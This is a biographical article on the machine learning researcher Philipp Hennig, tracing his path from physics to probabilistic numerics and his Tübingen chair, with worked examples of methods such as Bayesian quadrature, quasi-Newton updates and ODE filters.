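# Philipp Hennig: from physics to the Tübingen chair for the Methods of Machine Learning

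## Physics in Heidelberg and London, and a doctorate in Cambridge (2001–2011)

Philipp Hennig is a German computer scientist, trained as a physicist, who holds the Chair for the Methods of Machine Learning at the University of Tübingen. He is also a director of the Tübingen AI Center, a public research centre hosted by the university. He and colleagues abroad helped establish probabilistic numerics, a field that treats numerical calculation as inference and whose methods return a probability distribution over the answer rather than just one number. According to his university profile, *Prof. Dr. Philipp Hennig*, his interest in the links between computation and inference goes back to his doctorate in Cambridge.

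### Heidelberg, London and the electron microscope

Hennig studied physics at Heidelberg from October 2001 to March 2007 for the Diplom, a five-year German degree roughly equivalent to a master's. He spent 2004–05 as an exchange student at Imperial College London, on the theoretical physics master's course "Quantum Fields and Fundamental Forces". According to Hennig's *Curriculum Vitæ*, he passed every examination required for the London degree, but exchange students generally could not graduate.

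Hennig chose a more applied topic for his diploma thesis, which he began in April 2006. He joined Winfried Denk at the Max Planck Institute for Medical Research in Heidelberg and simulated electrons in a scanning electron microscope. The microscope fires a narrow beam at the surface of a solid block and, in the mode that interested Denk, counts the electrons that scatter back. With a cutting device inside the chamber, researchers can shave the block, image the new surface, and repeat until they have enough images to reconstruct a piece of tissue in three dimensions.

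Electrons wander inside the block before they escape, so an object a few nanometres below the beam, or to one side of it, also changes the count and blurs the image. A point-spread function describes this blur by giving the signal from one tiny object as a function of its position relative to the beam. If the signals of separate objects add up, this function is enough to calculate the image of any specimen, because the image is then the sum of the blurred images of the specimen's points.

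No formula describes an electron that scatters many times, so *Point-spread functions for backscattered imaging in the scanning electron microscope* (Hennig and Denk, 2007) used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random paths and averages over them. For each electron, the program drew the distance to the next collision, then the chemical element it hit, then the angle at which it flew off. In one batch of 1,000 paths, 74 electrons came back out. To map the point-spread function, Hennig and Denk moved a sphere four nanometres wide around the point of impact. The sphere contained osmium, a heavy metal biologists use as a stain.

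They first had to check that signals add up. The signals from two solid osmium spheres close together did not. At an osmium share of 7%, about the most that a biological stain reaches, the sum of the separate signals exceeded the joint signal by only 6 to 8%, even when the spheres touched. The main finding, which surprised them, was that the signal falls off with depth much faster than the density of the electrons that eventually re-emerge. Small structures in brain tissue should therefore be easier to locate in depth than the reach of the beam suggests.

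While simulating these electrons, Hennig became "enthralled by the concepts of probability and uncertainty", according to *Philipp Hennig*, a TU Darmstadt profile from when he co-taught a seminar there. This is understandable, since every number in the study was an average over random paths and carried a statistical error. Deeper in the block, the signal fell to the level of the noise, and subtracting the background sometimes left it slightly negative.

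### Inference and what it costs

The doctorate that followed rests on Bayes' theorem. Suppose, for example, that a player thinks a board game position is equally likely to be won or lost, so each possibility has a prior probability of 0.5. The likelihoods are the chances that random play ends in a win, say 70% from a won position and 40% from a lost one. If one random game from the position ends in a win, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.35 for "won" and 0.20 for "lost". Dividing 0.35 by the sum of the two, 0.55, gives a posterior probability of about 0.64 that the position is won. A second win raises it to 0.75.

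The division takes the most computation because its sum runs over every combination of the unknowns, and thirty yes-or-no unknowns already have more than a billion combinations. Continuous unknowns require integrals, most of which have no closed formula. Hennig (2010) gave this computational burden as the motivation for his whole doctoral thesis, *Approximate Inference in Graphical Models*. Approximate inference means computing a posterior roughly when the exact calculation would take too much computation.

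A graphical model helps to show where inference takes the most computation. It is a drawing of a probability distribution, with a node for each variable and links between variables that depend on each other directly. If the drawing is a tree, which has no loops, passing messages along the links gives every variable's posterior. A message is a small probability distribution that sums up what one side of the tree implies about the variable at the junction. One sweep from the leaves to a root and one back are enough, so the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of variables. If there are loops, the exact method has to merge variables into groups, and the computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest group.

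Gaussian processes extend the same reasoning to unknown functions. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian, meaning they follow a multidimensional bell curve. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two points correlate. With a sensible kernel for temperature, a reading at noon greatly narrows the range of likely temperatures at one o'clock but barely narrows it for next month. If the measurement noise is also Gaussian, the posterior can be computed exactly, but the computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

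### MacKay's group and Microsoft

In October 2007 Hennig joined David MacKay's Inference Group at the Cavendish Laboratory, Cambridge's physics department. His PhD was therefore in physics, although his thesis was on machine learning. Microsoft Research paid for it with a £66,000 scholarship, one of twenty it awarded across Europe. He interned at the company's Cambridge laboratory from July to October 2008 and was an external consultant until 2010. In the thesis he thanked two supervisors, MacKay and Microsoft's Thore Graepel. He dated it 14 November 2010 and defended it on 11 January 2011, and the examiners accepted it without corrections.

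MacKay was a physicist whose textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) treats decoding a noisy transmission and learning from data as the same kind of problem. In both, the goal is to find a posterior distribution over what produced the corrupted evidence. Hennig's thesis uses tools from MacKay's work on error-correcting codes, neural networks and models of language.

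Physics also influenced Hennig's attitude to machine learning. He suggested that the field might extend the effort of physics from the inanimate world to more complex systems, including human behaviour. He called his thesis "a collection of approximations and design tricks" and added that one could say much the same of condensed matter physics. Classical statisticians prefer estimators with proven guarantees, but Hennig argued that a slight change in the problem can invalidate such a proof, and that a missing proof is no reason to reject an algorithm that does better in experiments. He granted that some of the established approximations are known to fail in certain cases.

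His method was to write down a model of how the data arose, draw its graph, and approximate only the calculations that the graph showed to be too computationally demanding, testing each approximation separately. He applied it to three unrelated problems, in psychometrics, games and text. In psychometrics, he worked with the Cambridge psychologist Michal Kosinski, who had collected personality questionnaires on Facebook. They inferred traits from answers on a five-point scale and predicted withheld answers better overall than a standard model did. The problems in games and text grew out of the work with Microsoft.

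### The value of best play

Go was especially hard for game programs at the time because its tree of possible games has around 10⁴⁰⁰ nodes and it is difficult to find a formula for judging an unfinished position. The best programs used UCT, a method that plays many games to the end with random moves, averages the results, and favours moves that have done well or that it has seldom tried. Hennig and two Microsoft researchers, Graepel and David Stern, tried a Bayesian alternative in *Learning the Temperature of a Game*, a poster from about 2008. Their program kept a distribution over each move's reward instead of an average. In tests on the board game Amazons, it won 73% of its games against UCT with equal computing resources.

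They then took up the more ambitious question of what random play-outs imply about a position's value when both sides play perfectly. UCT passes results from a position only to those before it, not to its siblings, even though siblings differ by a single move and wins in a real game tree come in clusters. Hennig, Stern and Graepel (2010), in *Coherent Inference on Optimal Play in Game Trees*, built a model on that observation, with two numbers for each position. The score g measures who is ahead under random play. Every move changes it by a random Gaussian step of variance 1, and its sign at the end of the game decides the winner. The value v is the outcome under best play.

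Random play from a position with score g and ℓ moves left therefore wins with probability Φ(g/√ℓ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 2 with four moves left gives about 84%.

This example shows how information passes between positions, using illustrative numbers worked out from the model's rules. The starting position has a score of exactly 0. One move leads to a position P, and from P the players can go to A or B.

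1. P lies one random step from the start, so its score has mean 0 and variance 1. The message from P to A adds another step, which makes the variance 2.
2. The program plays randomly from A, and the game ends two moves later. Before anyone looks at the result, the final score has mean 0 and variance 4.
3. The first player wins, so the final score must be positive and the lower half of the bell curve drops out. The remaining half is no longer Gaussian. Expectation propagation, a method from Minka's *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, substitutes a Gaussian with the same mean, about 1.6, and the same variance, about 1.45.
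4. Messages carry the news back up the tree. The mean score of A rises to 0.8 and that of P to 0.4.
5. The next message from P down to B starts from the new belief about P, so B's mean score is now 0.4 as well, although no play-out has ever passed through B.

The program must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. The old play-out from A must have run through one of A's children, so when the program later explores a position below A, it divides the old message out. This loses a little information, but the program doesn't have to store every game.

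At the edge of the explored tree, v = g + Δ, where Δ is what perfect play from there on adds to the score. At the end of a game, Δ is 0. One move earlier, with b legal moves available, it is the largest of b random steps if the first player is to move and the smallest if the opponent is. Repeating this rule gives Δ for every earlier position, back to the start. The model treats positions alike if they have the same number of moves left, so the program can fill one table for the whole tree before the first play-out. For a game of d moves, the work grows with b × d, whereas a full search would need bᵈ steps. A simple implementation took about two minutes for a tree the size of Go's.

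The method is fast because it assumes that the unseen part of the tree looks like a typical random walk. It does not solve Go, and its results depend on whether that assumption holds. To test it, Hennig and colleagues followed one random game on the small 9×9 board for 71 moves and ran 1,000 play-outs from every legal move along the way. With purely random play-outs, the scores of sibling moves lay close to the bell curve. With cleverer play-outs, modelled on the leading program MoGo, extreme scores became more common, and Hennig conceded in his thesis that the model "arguably becomes invalid" for the last twenty moves or so. The paper had described it as "a strikingly good model of Go", which became "a meaningful model" in the thesis. One game on a small board is weak evidence for either description.

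The method was rarely much better than plain UCT at choosing moves, but its purpose was to produce probabilistic training data for a program that would learn to judge positions by their features. Three months after the paper appeared, Tesauro and colleagues published a very similar algorithm that they had developed independently. Their algorithm is guaranteed to reach the exact best-play values with enough play-outs. Hennig acknowledged in his thesis that his own estimates can be arbitrarily wrong where the model is wrong. However, they cover parts of the tree that the search has not yet reached.

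### Topics that depend on who is writing

A topic model treats a document as an unordered bag of words drawn from a mixture of topics, each a probability distribution over the vocabulary. In the standard version, latent Dirichlet allocation, every document's mixture has the same prior, regardless of who wrote the document or when. In *Kernel Topic Models*, Hennig, Stern and colleagues (2011) used a Gaussian process to make the mixture depend on facts such as author and date, so that the model assigns similar mixtures to two speeches by the same president in neighbouring years before it processes their words.

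The two halves of this model cannot be combined directly. The part that counts words uses Dirichlet distributions over proportions that add up to 1, while a Gaussian process needs Gaussians over unrestricted real numbers. MacKay had shown in 1998 that a Gaussian is a good approximation to a Dirichlet after a change of coordinates. Hennig built this into a two-way conversion, the "Laplace bridge". It turns a Dirichlet with parameters α₁ to α_K, one for each topic, into a set of Gaussians. The k-th Gaussian's mean is log α_k minus the average of all the logarithms. For a large number of topics, its variance is roughly 1/α_k, so it shrinks as more words point to that topic.

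With ten topics, the model's perplexity on the US presidents' State of the Union addresses was about 12% lower than that of its closest competitor, a linear model by Mimno and McCallum. Perplexity is in effect a model's uncertainty about each word, expressed as a number of equally likely words, so lower is better. But the comparison used the same speeches the models were trained on, which favors the more flexible model. The result is evidence of a closer fit, and doesn't show how well the model would predict new speeches. The required computation also grows with the cube of the number of documents, which limits the method to small and medium-sized collections.

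For the thesis, Hennig had built a faster version that replaced the Gaussian process with a simple linear regression. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of documents, and it can learn from a stream of Twitter messages in a single pass. Microsoft was already using results from that chapter commercially when he submitted the thesis. The company had applied for a patent in October 2010, with Hennig as first-named inventor, and received it in February 2014.

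## The Max Planck Institute and probabilistic numerics (2011–2018)

In March 2011, two months after defending his thesis, Hennig moved to Tübingen as a postdoc in Bernhard Schölkopf's Department of Empirical Inference at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He became a research scientist there in July 2011 and a senior research scientist in March 2013. His doctorate had dealt with inference that takes too much computation, and in Tübingen he studied computation itself as a kind of inference.

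From April 2015 Hennig led his own group with an Emmy Noether grant for early-career researchers from the German Research Foundation (DFG), worth about €840,000 over five years. His CV listed the post among those that Schölkopf's department "hosted or funded", so he was not yet fully separate from the department.

That changed in September 2016, when he became an independent Max Planck group leader. The post was at the W2 salary level, equivalent to an associate professor, and came with five years of funding from the Max Planck Society. The amount is confidential, but the CV describes it as enough for a medium-sized group. The group was one of the first of this kind at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, according to the institute's *Computation is Inference*. Hennig returned the Emmy Noether grant after two years because the new money replaced it. The Max Planck Society became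 the main funder in December 2016, according to the institute's *Probabilistic Numerics Group* page. Three doctoral students had started with Hennig before 2015, and five more joined between April 2015 and March 2017. In 2018 he moved to the university with a Starting Grant he had won from the European Research Council (ERC) the year before.

### How a calculation becomes an inference

Numerical methods approximate quantities that have no simple formula, such as most integrals, the lowest points of many functions and the solutions of many differential equations. An integral depends on a function's values at infinitely many points, but a computer can evaluate only finitely many of them. Probabilistic numerics uses those computed values as data to turn a prior over the function into a posterior over the integral. The probabilities represent only missing information, since nothing about the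 task is random.

For example, suppose a program must compute the integral of x² from 0 to 1, which is exactly 1/3, but can only evaluate x² at chosen points.

1. The prior is Brownian motion, the jagged path of a particle under random pushes. The path starts at 0, and over an interval of length h it changes by a Gaussian step with mean 0 and variance h. This prior puts the integral at 0 ± 0.58, where the second number is one standard deviation.
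2. The program evaluates the function at 0, ½ and 1 and gets 0, 0.25 and 1.
3. Only paths through these three points remain possible. Their average is a straight line from each point to the next. The area under the two lines is 0.0625 + 0.3125 = 0.375, which is the answer that the trapezoidal rule from school mathematics gives.
4. Between the points, the paths still spread out around the lines. This leaves the area over each interval with a variance of h³/12. For two intervals of length ½ the variances add up to 0.0208, and the standard deviation is 0.144.

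With N equal intervals, the standard deviation is 1/(N√12).

| Intervals | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.144 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.072 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 0.336 | 0.036 | 0.003 |

Each time the number of intervals doubles, the error falls fourfold but the stated uncertainty only halves. Brownian paths are so jagged that they have no slope anywhere, whereas x² is smooth and stays close to the straight lines. Because the prior is for a much rougher function, the method is underconfident, increasingly so as the grid gets finer. With the scale of the prior fixed at 1, the uncertainty also does not depend on the values that the program found, so any other function would get the same ±0.144 from the same three points.

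### Who had the idea

This example predates Hennig's work. *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics* (Oates and Sullivan, 2019) traces it to Albert Sul'din, a mathematician in Kazan who showed in 1959 that the trapezoidal rule has the smallest mean squared error for Brownian paths. Sul'din was still looking for the best single number. In 1972, Frederick Michael Larkin, who had moved from the UK Atomic Energy Authority to Queen's University in Canada, made the whole posterior distribution the result of the calculation.

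Few people noticed the work of Sul'din and Larkin, which was ahead of the computers then available. In 1988 Persi Diaconis repeated Sul'din's observation and asked which other classical methods had a Bayesian interpretation. Anthony O'Hagan returned to integration in 1991, and at about the same time John Skilling proposed a Bayesian solver for differential equations. *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (Hennig, Osborne and Girolami, 2015) cited Diaconis, O'Hagan and Skilling, but neither Sul'din nor Larkin.

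Hennig and others turned these scattered proposals into a field. They found Bayesian interpretations for standard methods in optimisation, linear algebra and differential equations, and brought together people who had worked separately. Hennig co-organised a workshop on probabilistic numerics at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in December 2012, and several more followed. Oates and Sullivan credit the 2015 paper with uniting an "intermittent stream" of earlier ideas, and a later paper by Jon Cockayne and colleagues with providing the formal foundations. Both work in the field themselves, and Oates organised a workshop with Hennig in 2015, but they properly acknowledge the older work and their division of the credit seems fair.

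### Finding the lowest point

Hennig began with optimisation. Newton's method searches for a function's minimum using the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the function curves. Computing the Hessian often takes too much computation, so quasi-Newton methods estimate it from changes in the gradient, the vector of slopes. If a step s changes the gradient by y, the Hessian B should roughly satisfy y = Bs. For a function of N variables, this gives N equations for N² unknown entries.

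Among the matrices that satisfy the equation, classical methods choose the one closest to the previous estimate. Hennig and Kiefel (2012) showed in *Quasi-Newton Methods* that this matrix is a posterior mean. The measure of distance corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on the previous estimate, and the equation y = Bs is treated as an observation without noise. Different priors lead to different classical methods, including BFGS, one of the most widely used.

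For example, suppose a problem has two variables, the previous estimate of the Hessian has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a step of (1, 0) changes the gradient by (3, 1). The simplest prior gives a new estimate with rows (3, 0) and (1, 1), which matches the update that Broyden published in 1965. This estimate fits the observation but lacks the symmetry of a true Hessian. Using the observation a second time, with rows and columns swapped, gives a symmetric estimate with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1).

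This second use of the data is a shortcut that makes the estimate symmetric, but almost every other matrix drawn from the posterior is still asymmetric. Hennig and Kiefel found a similar flaw in BFGS. Under mild conditions, BFGS guarantees an estimate that curves upwards in every direction, as a function does around a minimum, but the prior behind it also allows matrices that curve downwards. They therefore doubted that the guarantee explains why BFGS works so well.

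They also built a new method that uses a Gaussian process to let the Hessian vary from place to place. The older methods keep only the last gradient from each line search, while the new one uses every gradient. It clearly beat them in an average over 20 random problems with 200 variables, but Hennig and Kiefel warned that the advantage was not always so large. It was also less numerically stable near the minimum, so their program switched to BFGS for the last few steps. *On the construction of probabilistic Newton-type algorithms* (2017), a paper by other researchers, calls the reinterpretation "enlightening" and uses it to look for further algorithms.

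Gradients are often unavailable when each evaluation of a function means drilling a borehole or building a prototype. *Entropy Search for Information-Efficient Global Optimization* (Hennig and Schuler, 2011; published in a journal in 2012) addressed this case. Like earlier methods, Entropy Search uses a Gaussian process. The earlier methods evaluated the function where a low value seemed likely, while Entropy Search evaluates it where the result should reveal most about the location of the minimum, even if the value there is likely to be high.

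1. It fits a Gaussian process to the evaluations so far.
2. It selects about 50 representative points and estimates the probability that each is the minimum. This calculation uses expectation propagation, the approximation that Hennig had used for game trees.
3. For each possible next evaluation, it predicts the range of results and how each would change those probabilities.
4. It chooses the evaluation with the largest expected drop in entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Four equally likely locations have an entropy of 2 bits. If one has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, the entropy is about 1.36 bits.

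The program looks only one evaluation ahead, because planning a whole sequence would take exponentially more computation. Even so, each choice took about 10 seconds. Hennig and Schuler first tested it on 40 two-dimensional functions drawn from the same prior the program used. Its final error was almost ten times smaller than the best competitor's. On 30 functions drawn from a different prior, all the Gaussian process methods did worse and Entropy Search was barely ahead. The first test shows what the method can do with a correct prior, which users will rarely have.

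*Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery* (2025) credits Hennig and Schuler with the first rule of this kind and describes a later version, Predictive Entropy Search, that is easier to compute. The Tübingen group reported uses of Entropy Search in robotics and automated machine learning.

### Differential equations and noisy gradients

An ordinary differential equation gives the slope of an unknown curve, and a solver reconstructs the curve from its starting value. Euler's method follows the initial slope for a whole step. If the slope always equals the height and the curve starts at 1, a step of 0.5 leads to 1.5, while the true value is about 1.65. Runge-Kutta methods evaluate more slopes within the step. The midpoint rule, for example, first goes half a step, to 1.25, then uses the slope there for the whole step, which gives 1.625. In a method of order p, the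 error of one step shrinks at least as fast as the step length to the power p + 1.

In *Probabilistic Solutions to Differential Equations and their Application to Riemannian Statistics* (2013), Hennig and Søren Hauberg treated the slopes as observations of a Gaussian process. Their solver returned a distribution over curves, but it did not have the accuracy guarantees of Runge-Kutta methods. It later turned out to lack even the first-order convergence of Euler's method.

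In *Probabilistic ODE Solvers with Runge-Kutta Means* (2014), Schober, Duvenaud and Hennig solved this problem with a different prior, Brownian motion integrated one to three times. Each integration makes the paths smoother. With one integration, the posterior mean after a step exactly matches the result of Euler's method. With two or three, it matches Runge-Kutta methods of order two or three, respectively. Both of these higher orders require an infinitely broad prior, and the third also requires a slope from a point that is usually not on the posterior mean.

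The exact match also ends after the first step. Runge-Kutta methods then restart from the current estimate as if it were exact, so they do not track the accumulated error. Schober and colleagues tried continuing without a restart. In simple tests, the uncertainty then grew along the curve, as it should, and the estimate was more accurate. However, the established theory of Runge-Kutta methods no longer applies to this approach, and they left a closer analysis for later.

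The once-integrated Brownian prior also proved useful for training neural networks. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method at the time, computes each gradient from a small random sample of the data, which makes the gradient noisy. The user has to choose the step length, called the learning rate, by trial and error. Without noise, a "line search" can set the length automatically. It tries lengths until the function has fallen far enough and its slope has flattened enough. Noise breaks this procedure because each trial permanently narrows the range of lengths left to try, so one misleading value can rule out the right step.

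Mahsereci and Hennig (2015), in *Probabilistic Line Searches for Stochastic Optimization*, replaced these yes-or-no decisions with probabilities. Their program fits a Gaussian process to the noisy values and slopes along the line, and accepts a step if the probability that both conditions hold is above 0.3. Otherwise it tries another length, chosen for its expected improvement and its chance of meeting the conditions. The prior makes the posterior mean a chain of cubic curves, so a simple formula gives its low points. Computing one probability took about 100 microseconds on a laptop, and a search needed fewer than 50 of these computations.

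In their experiments, this effectively removed the need to set a learning rate. The method still has settings, such as the 0.3 threshold, but Mahsereci and Hennig fixed them in advance. It changes only the length of a step, so it cannot correct a poor direction. NIPS selected both this paper and the one on Runge-Kutta methods for full oral presentations, which according to Hennig's CV went to fewer than 1% of submissions.

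### The programme of 2015

The paper with Michael Osborne of Oxford and Mark Girolami of Warwick was a "call to arms" for the field. It reduced a probabilistic numerical method to a joint probability distribution, which links the unknown answer to the numbers a computer can calculate, and a rule for choosing the next calculation. Methods for integration, linear algebra, optimisation and differential equations all fit this description.

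One of its examples was removing atmospheric blur from a series of astronomical images, which required solving 40 similar systems of linear equations. Hennig had already shown that conjugate gradients, a standard solver for such systems, also computes a posterior mean. Hennig and colleagues used the posterior from each system as the prior for the next. On later systems, the solver started with an error about ten times smaller and needed fewer steps. Numerical analysts already knew this technique under another name, as the paper acknowledged, but they had needed a special derivation for it, whereas the Bayesian version follows from the ordinary rules of inference.

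The long-term aim was to connect chains of calculations. An autonomous machine may fit a model to data, predict the future with a differential equation and search for the best action. Ordinary methods usually pass a single number from one stage to the next, and errors can build up unnoticed. If each stage passed on a distribution, the machine could identify which stage contributed most of the error and focus its computing time there. It could also stop a calculation early if the inputs were too rough to justify more precision. Hennig and colleagues called this goal distant and conceded that formal analysis, efficient software and convincing applications were at an early stage.

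### Calibration, priors and cost

A stated uncertainty is useful only if it matches the actual errors, and in the x² example it does not. The usual response is to estimate the prior from the same evaluations. Choosing the scale of the Brownian motion that best fits the computed values reduces the standard deviation from 0.144 to 0.114 for two intervals, and from 0.072 to 0.041 for four. Going from two intervals to four now shrinks the standard deviation almost threefold instead of twofold, but the error shrinks fourfold. Adjusting the scale doesn't help enough if the prior has the wrong degree of smoothness. Schober and colleagues admitted that even defining good calibration for a differential equation solver is hard.

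The results depend on the choice of prior. Hennig and colleagues integrated a smooth function twice, once with the prior behind the trapezoidal rule and once with a much smoother prior. The smoother prior gave faster convergence and more realistic uncertainty. On a rough function the result was reversed, and the smoother prior was badly overconfident. They defended the approach by arguing that classical methods make such assumptions too, but leave them unstated. They added that a computer has the function's source code and could in principle check how smooth the function is. The first argument is convincing, but the second was a proposal for future methods and did not yet help anyone choose a prior.

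Many numerical analysts also question the need to compute a distribution when a program can refine its grid until a standard error estimate is small enough. For x² they are right, because a finer grid takes almost no extra computation. Oates and Sullivan reply that the approach is meant for problems where reaching a precise answer takes more resources than quantifying the uncertainty of a rough one. Entropy Search is a good example, since 10 seconds of computation is little compared with the cost of a borehole. It belongs to a wider family of methods called Bayesian optimisation, which grew out of work by Jonas Močkus in the 1970s. By 2019 Bayesian optimisation was the field's greatest practical success and had entered commercial software. Other probabilistic methods had found far less use, and the field still lacked a shared software library.

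## The Tübingen chair and the two European grants (2018–2026)

On 1 May 2018 Hennig became a full professor in the University of Tübingen's computer science department, where he took the new Chair for the Methods of Machine Learning. He kept an adjunct position at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, according to his farewell note on its website. He led his group there until October 2018, when it moved to the university.

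His first ERC project began on the same day as the professorship. PANAMA, short for "Probabilistic Automated Numerical Analysis in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence", had a Starting Grant of €1.45 million under a contract dated 17 October 2017. *Philipp Hennig receives prestigious ERC Starting Grant* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, 2017) puts the success rate at one in ten, but the ERC funded 406 of 3,085 proposals that year, or about 13%.

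### What PANAMA set out to do

Programmers usually pick numerical methods from a toolbox of general-purpose routines, many of them decades old. They are often inefficient on a particular task and can be unsafe on problems they were not designed for. According to the University of Tübingen's *PANAMA* page, the plan was for a parser to read an AI model's source code and construct suitable methods from it. While running, these methods would check whether they suited the task and adapt if they did not. The main test problem was marginal inference, which means summing or integrating over all the unknowns the user is not interested in. Hennig's doctoral thesis had started from the same difficulty.

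PANAMA ended on 28 February 2023. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, summarises the project's final report in *Periodic Reporting for period 4*. The summary describes new methods for simulation, linear algebra and optimisation, along with several software libraries, but does not mention a parser. According to CORDIS's *New numerical software tools to give AI a boost*, some automation came from automatic differentiation, in which software works out a program's derivatives from its code. This is useful, but more modest than the original plan.

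### Simulation as filtering

According to the final report, PANAMA's most fundamental advance was arguably in simulation. It had been unclear what theory applied to the 2014 solvers after the first step. Hennig and colleagues found an answer in the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects. The filter predicts where the object will be next, then corrects the prediction with a new sensor reading. In a differential equation solver, the equation replaces the sensor, because it gives the slope that the curve should have at any height.

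In a simple version, the prior is Brownian motion integrated once. The filter stores an estimate m of the curve's height and an estimate v of its slope. If f(m) is the slope that the equation requires at height m, a step of length h works like this:

- Prediction: m⁻ = m + h·v
- Correction: m_new = m⁻ + (h/2)·(f(m⁻) − v), and v_new = f(m⁻)
- Uncertainty: the variance of the height grows by σ²h³/12, where σ is the scale of the Brownian motion

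Take again the curve that starts at 1 and whose slope always equals its height, with steps of 0.5.

1. The filter starts with m = 1 and v = 1, and predicts a height of 1.5.
2. At that height the equation requires a slope of 1.5, which is 0.5 more than v. The correction adds 0.25 × 0.5, giving 1.625. The true value is about 1.649.
3. The second step starts with a slope of 1.5 and predicts 2.375. The slope is now 0.875 too low, and the correction gives 2.594. The true value is about 2.718.
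4. The gaps of 0.5 and 0.875 also indicate how much the slope varies. Dividing their squares by h and averaging gives σ² ≈ 1.02. After two steps the standard deviation is therefore about 0.15, and the actual error is 0.12.

The h³/12 also appeared in the trapezoidal rule for the same reason. The correction averages the slopes at the two ends of the step. One example cannot establish that the error bars are reliable, but it shows how uncertainty from the first step carries into the second.

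The computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The project's publication list on CORDIS, *Probabilistic Automated Numerical Analysis in Machine learning and Artificial intelligence*, includes a 2020 paper by Kersting, Sullivan and Hennig on how fast such filters converge, and a 2022 paper on equations with millions of dimensions. Filters can also process real measurements between steps. In 2021 Schmidt, Krämer and Hennig used this to infer a curve from both a differential equation and data. This idea became central to the second ERC project.

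### Stopping a calculation early

Exact inference with a Gaussian process takes too much computation for large datasets, so users have to stop early or approximate. In 2022 Jonathan Wenger, who had worked with Hennig in Tübingen, introduced "computation-aware" Gaussian processes with colleagues. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) explains that these quantify computational uncertainty, the uncertainty that remains because the solver has not finished.

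Suppose the aim is to predict a value with prior variance k₀. The vector k holds its covariances with the measurements, and the matrix K holds the covariances among the measurements. The exact posterior variance is k₀ − kᵀK⁻¹k. A solver that stops early has only an approximation C of the inverse K⁻¹, and the total variance splits into two parts:

k₀ − kᵀCk = (k₀ − kᵀK⁻¹k) + kᵀ(K⁻¹ − C)k

The first part comes from too little data and the second from too little computation. For example, suppose two noise-free measurements each have a prior variance of 1, a correlation of 0.6 with the unknown value and 0.2 with each other. If the unknown value's prior variance k₀ is also 1, the exact posterior variance is 0.40. A solver that has processed only the first measurement gives 0.64. The extra 0.24 is computational uncertainty, and it disappears once the solver processes the second measurement.

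The reported variance can therefore shrink towards the exact variance but never fall below it. Stopping early leaves the reported variance larger, although a bad prior can still make the model overconfident. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* extends this method from solving linear equations to other functions of a matrix.

### Deep learning, with and without error bars

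The noise in a stochastic gradient depends on the size of the random batch. If the gradients of single examples have a standard deviation of 2, the average over 100 of them has a standard deviation of 0.2. Common software returned the average and discarded the information about its noise. BackPACK, a tool by Dangel, Kunstner and Hennig (2020), computes information like this during the ordinary gradient calculation. Cockpit (2021), by Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, displays it during training to help engineers find out why a run is failing.

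PANAMA also helped turn trained networks into probabilistic models. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior over a network's weights with a Gaussian whose mean is the trained weights and whose covariance is H⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the training loss at that point. For a single weight, raising the curvature H from 4 to 100 reduces the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1, because a small change in the weight then worsens the fit much more. *Laplace Redux* (2021), which Hennig wrote with Daxberger, Kristiadi and others, made the method easier to use. The method needs no retraining, but it describes only the neighbourhood of one solution, and a large network has many others that fit about equally well.

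The group also compared training methods. Frank Schneider and Hennig published a benchmark suite, DeepOBS, in 2019. Both later worked with researchers from Google, Meta and elsewhere on AlgoPerf, a competition that measures how long a method takes to train a network to a fixed target on fixed hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first round, which had 18 entries from 10 teams and required about 4,000 training runs.

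When entrants could try several settings, Distributed Shampoo won, averaging about 28% faster than the baseline over eight tasks. Adam, the popular standard, scales the step for each weight separately, while Shampoo also accounts for how weights interact. When no outside tuning was allowed, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by about 8%. These averages are rough because no entry reached all eight targets, and a missed target was counted as if the method had reached it just after time ran out.

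Schneider, but not Hennig, worked on a follow-up, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 entries on nine tasks without outside tuning. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, although it reached only six of the targets. Another method, Muon, rose from sixth place to first when the targets were made 12% easier, so the ranking depends heavily on how difficult the targets are.

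Neither Shampoo nor Schedule-Free AdamW is a probabilistic numerical method. Hennig's 2015 probabilistic line search was designed to remove the learning rate, but conventional optimisers came closest to training without tuning in the AlgoPerf competition. His group's contribution was to help measure progress fairly.

### The textbook, ProbNum and teaching

In 2022 Cambridge University Press published *Probabilistic Numerics: Computation as Machine Learning*, a textbook by Hennig, Michael Osborne and Hans Kersting that is also available online. Hennig called it the first book to treat computation directly from the perspective of inference.

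The field had also lacked a shared software library. *ProbNum* (Wenger, Krämer and colleagues, 2021) introduced one for Python, and ten of the paper's twelve authors, including Hennig, were in Tübingen. The library solves linear systems and ordinary differential equations, computes integrals, and returns a probability distribution in each case. Many of its commands resemble those of NumPy and SciPy, the standard Python packages for numerical work, so users can switch to them without knowing how the solvers work. Researchers can also replace single components to build new methods. The first version had no solvers for optimisation or partial differential equations, and Wenger and colleagues called it an initial step towards passing uncertainty through whole chains of calculations.

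The chair offers a course called "Probabilistic Machine Learning". A lecture series on "The Numerics of Machine Learning" has been free to watch online since January 2023, according to the research network Cyber Valley. Hennig was Dean of Studies for the computer science department from October 2022 to October 2025, according to his University of Tübingen profile.

### ANUBIS

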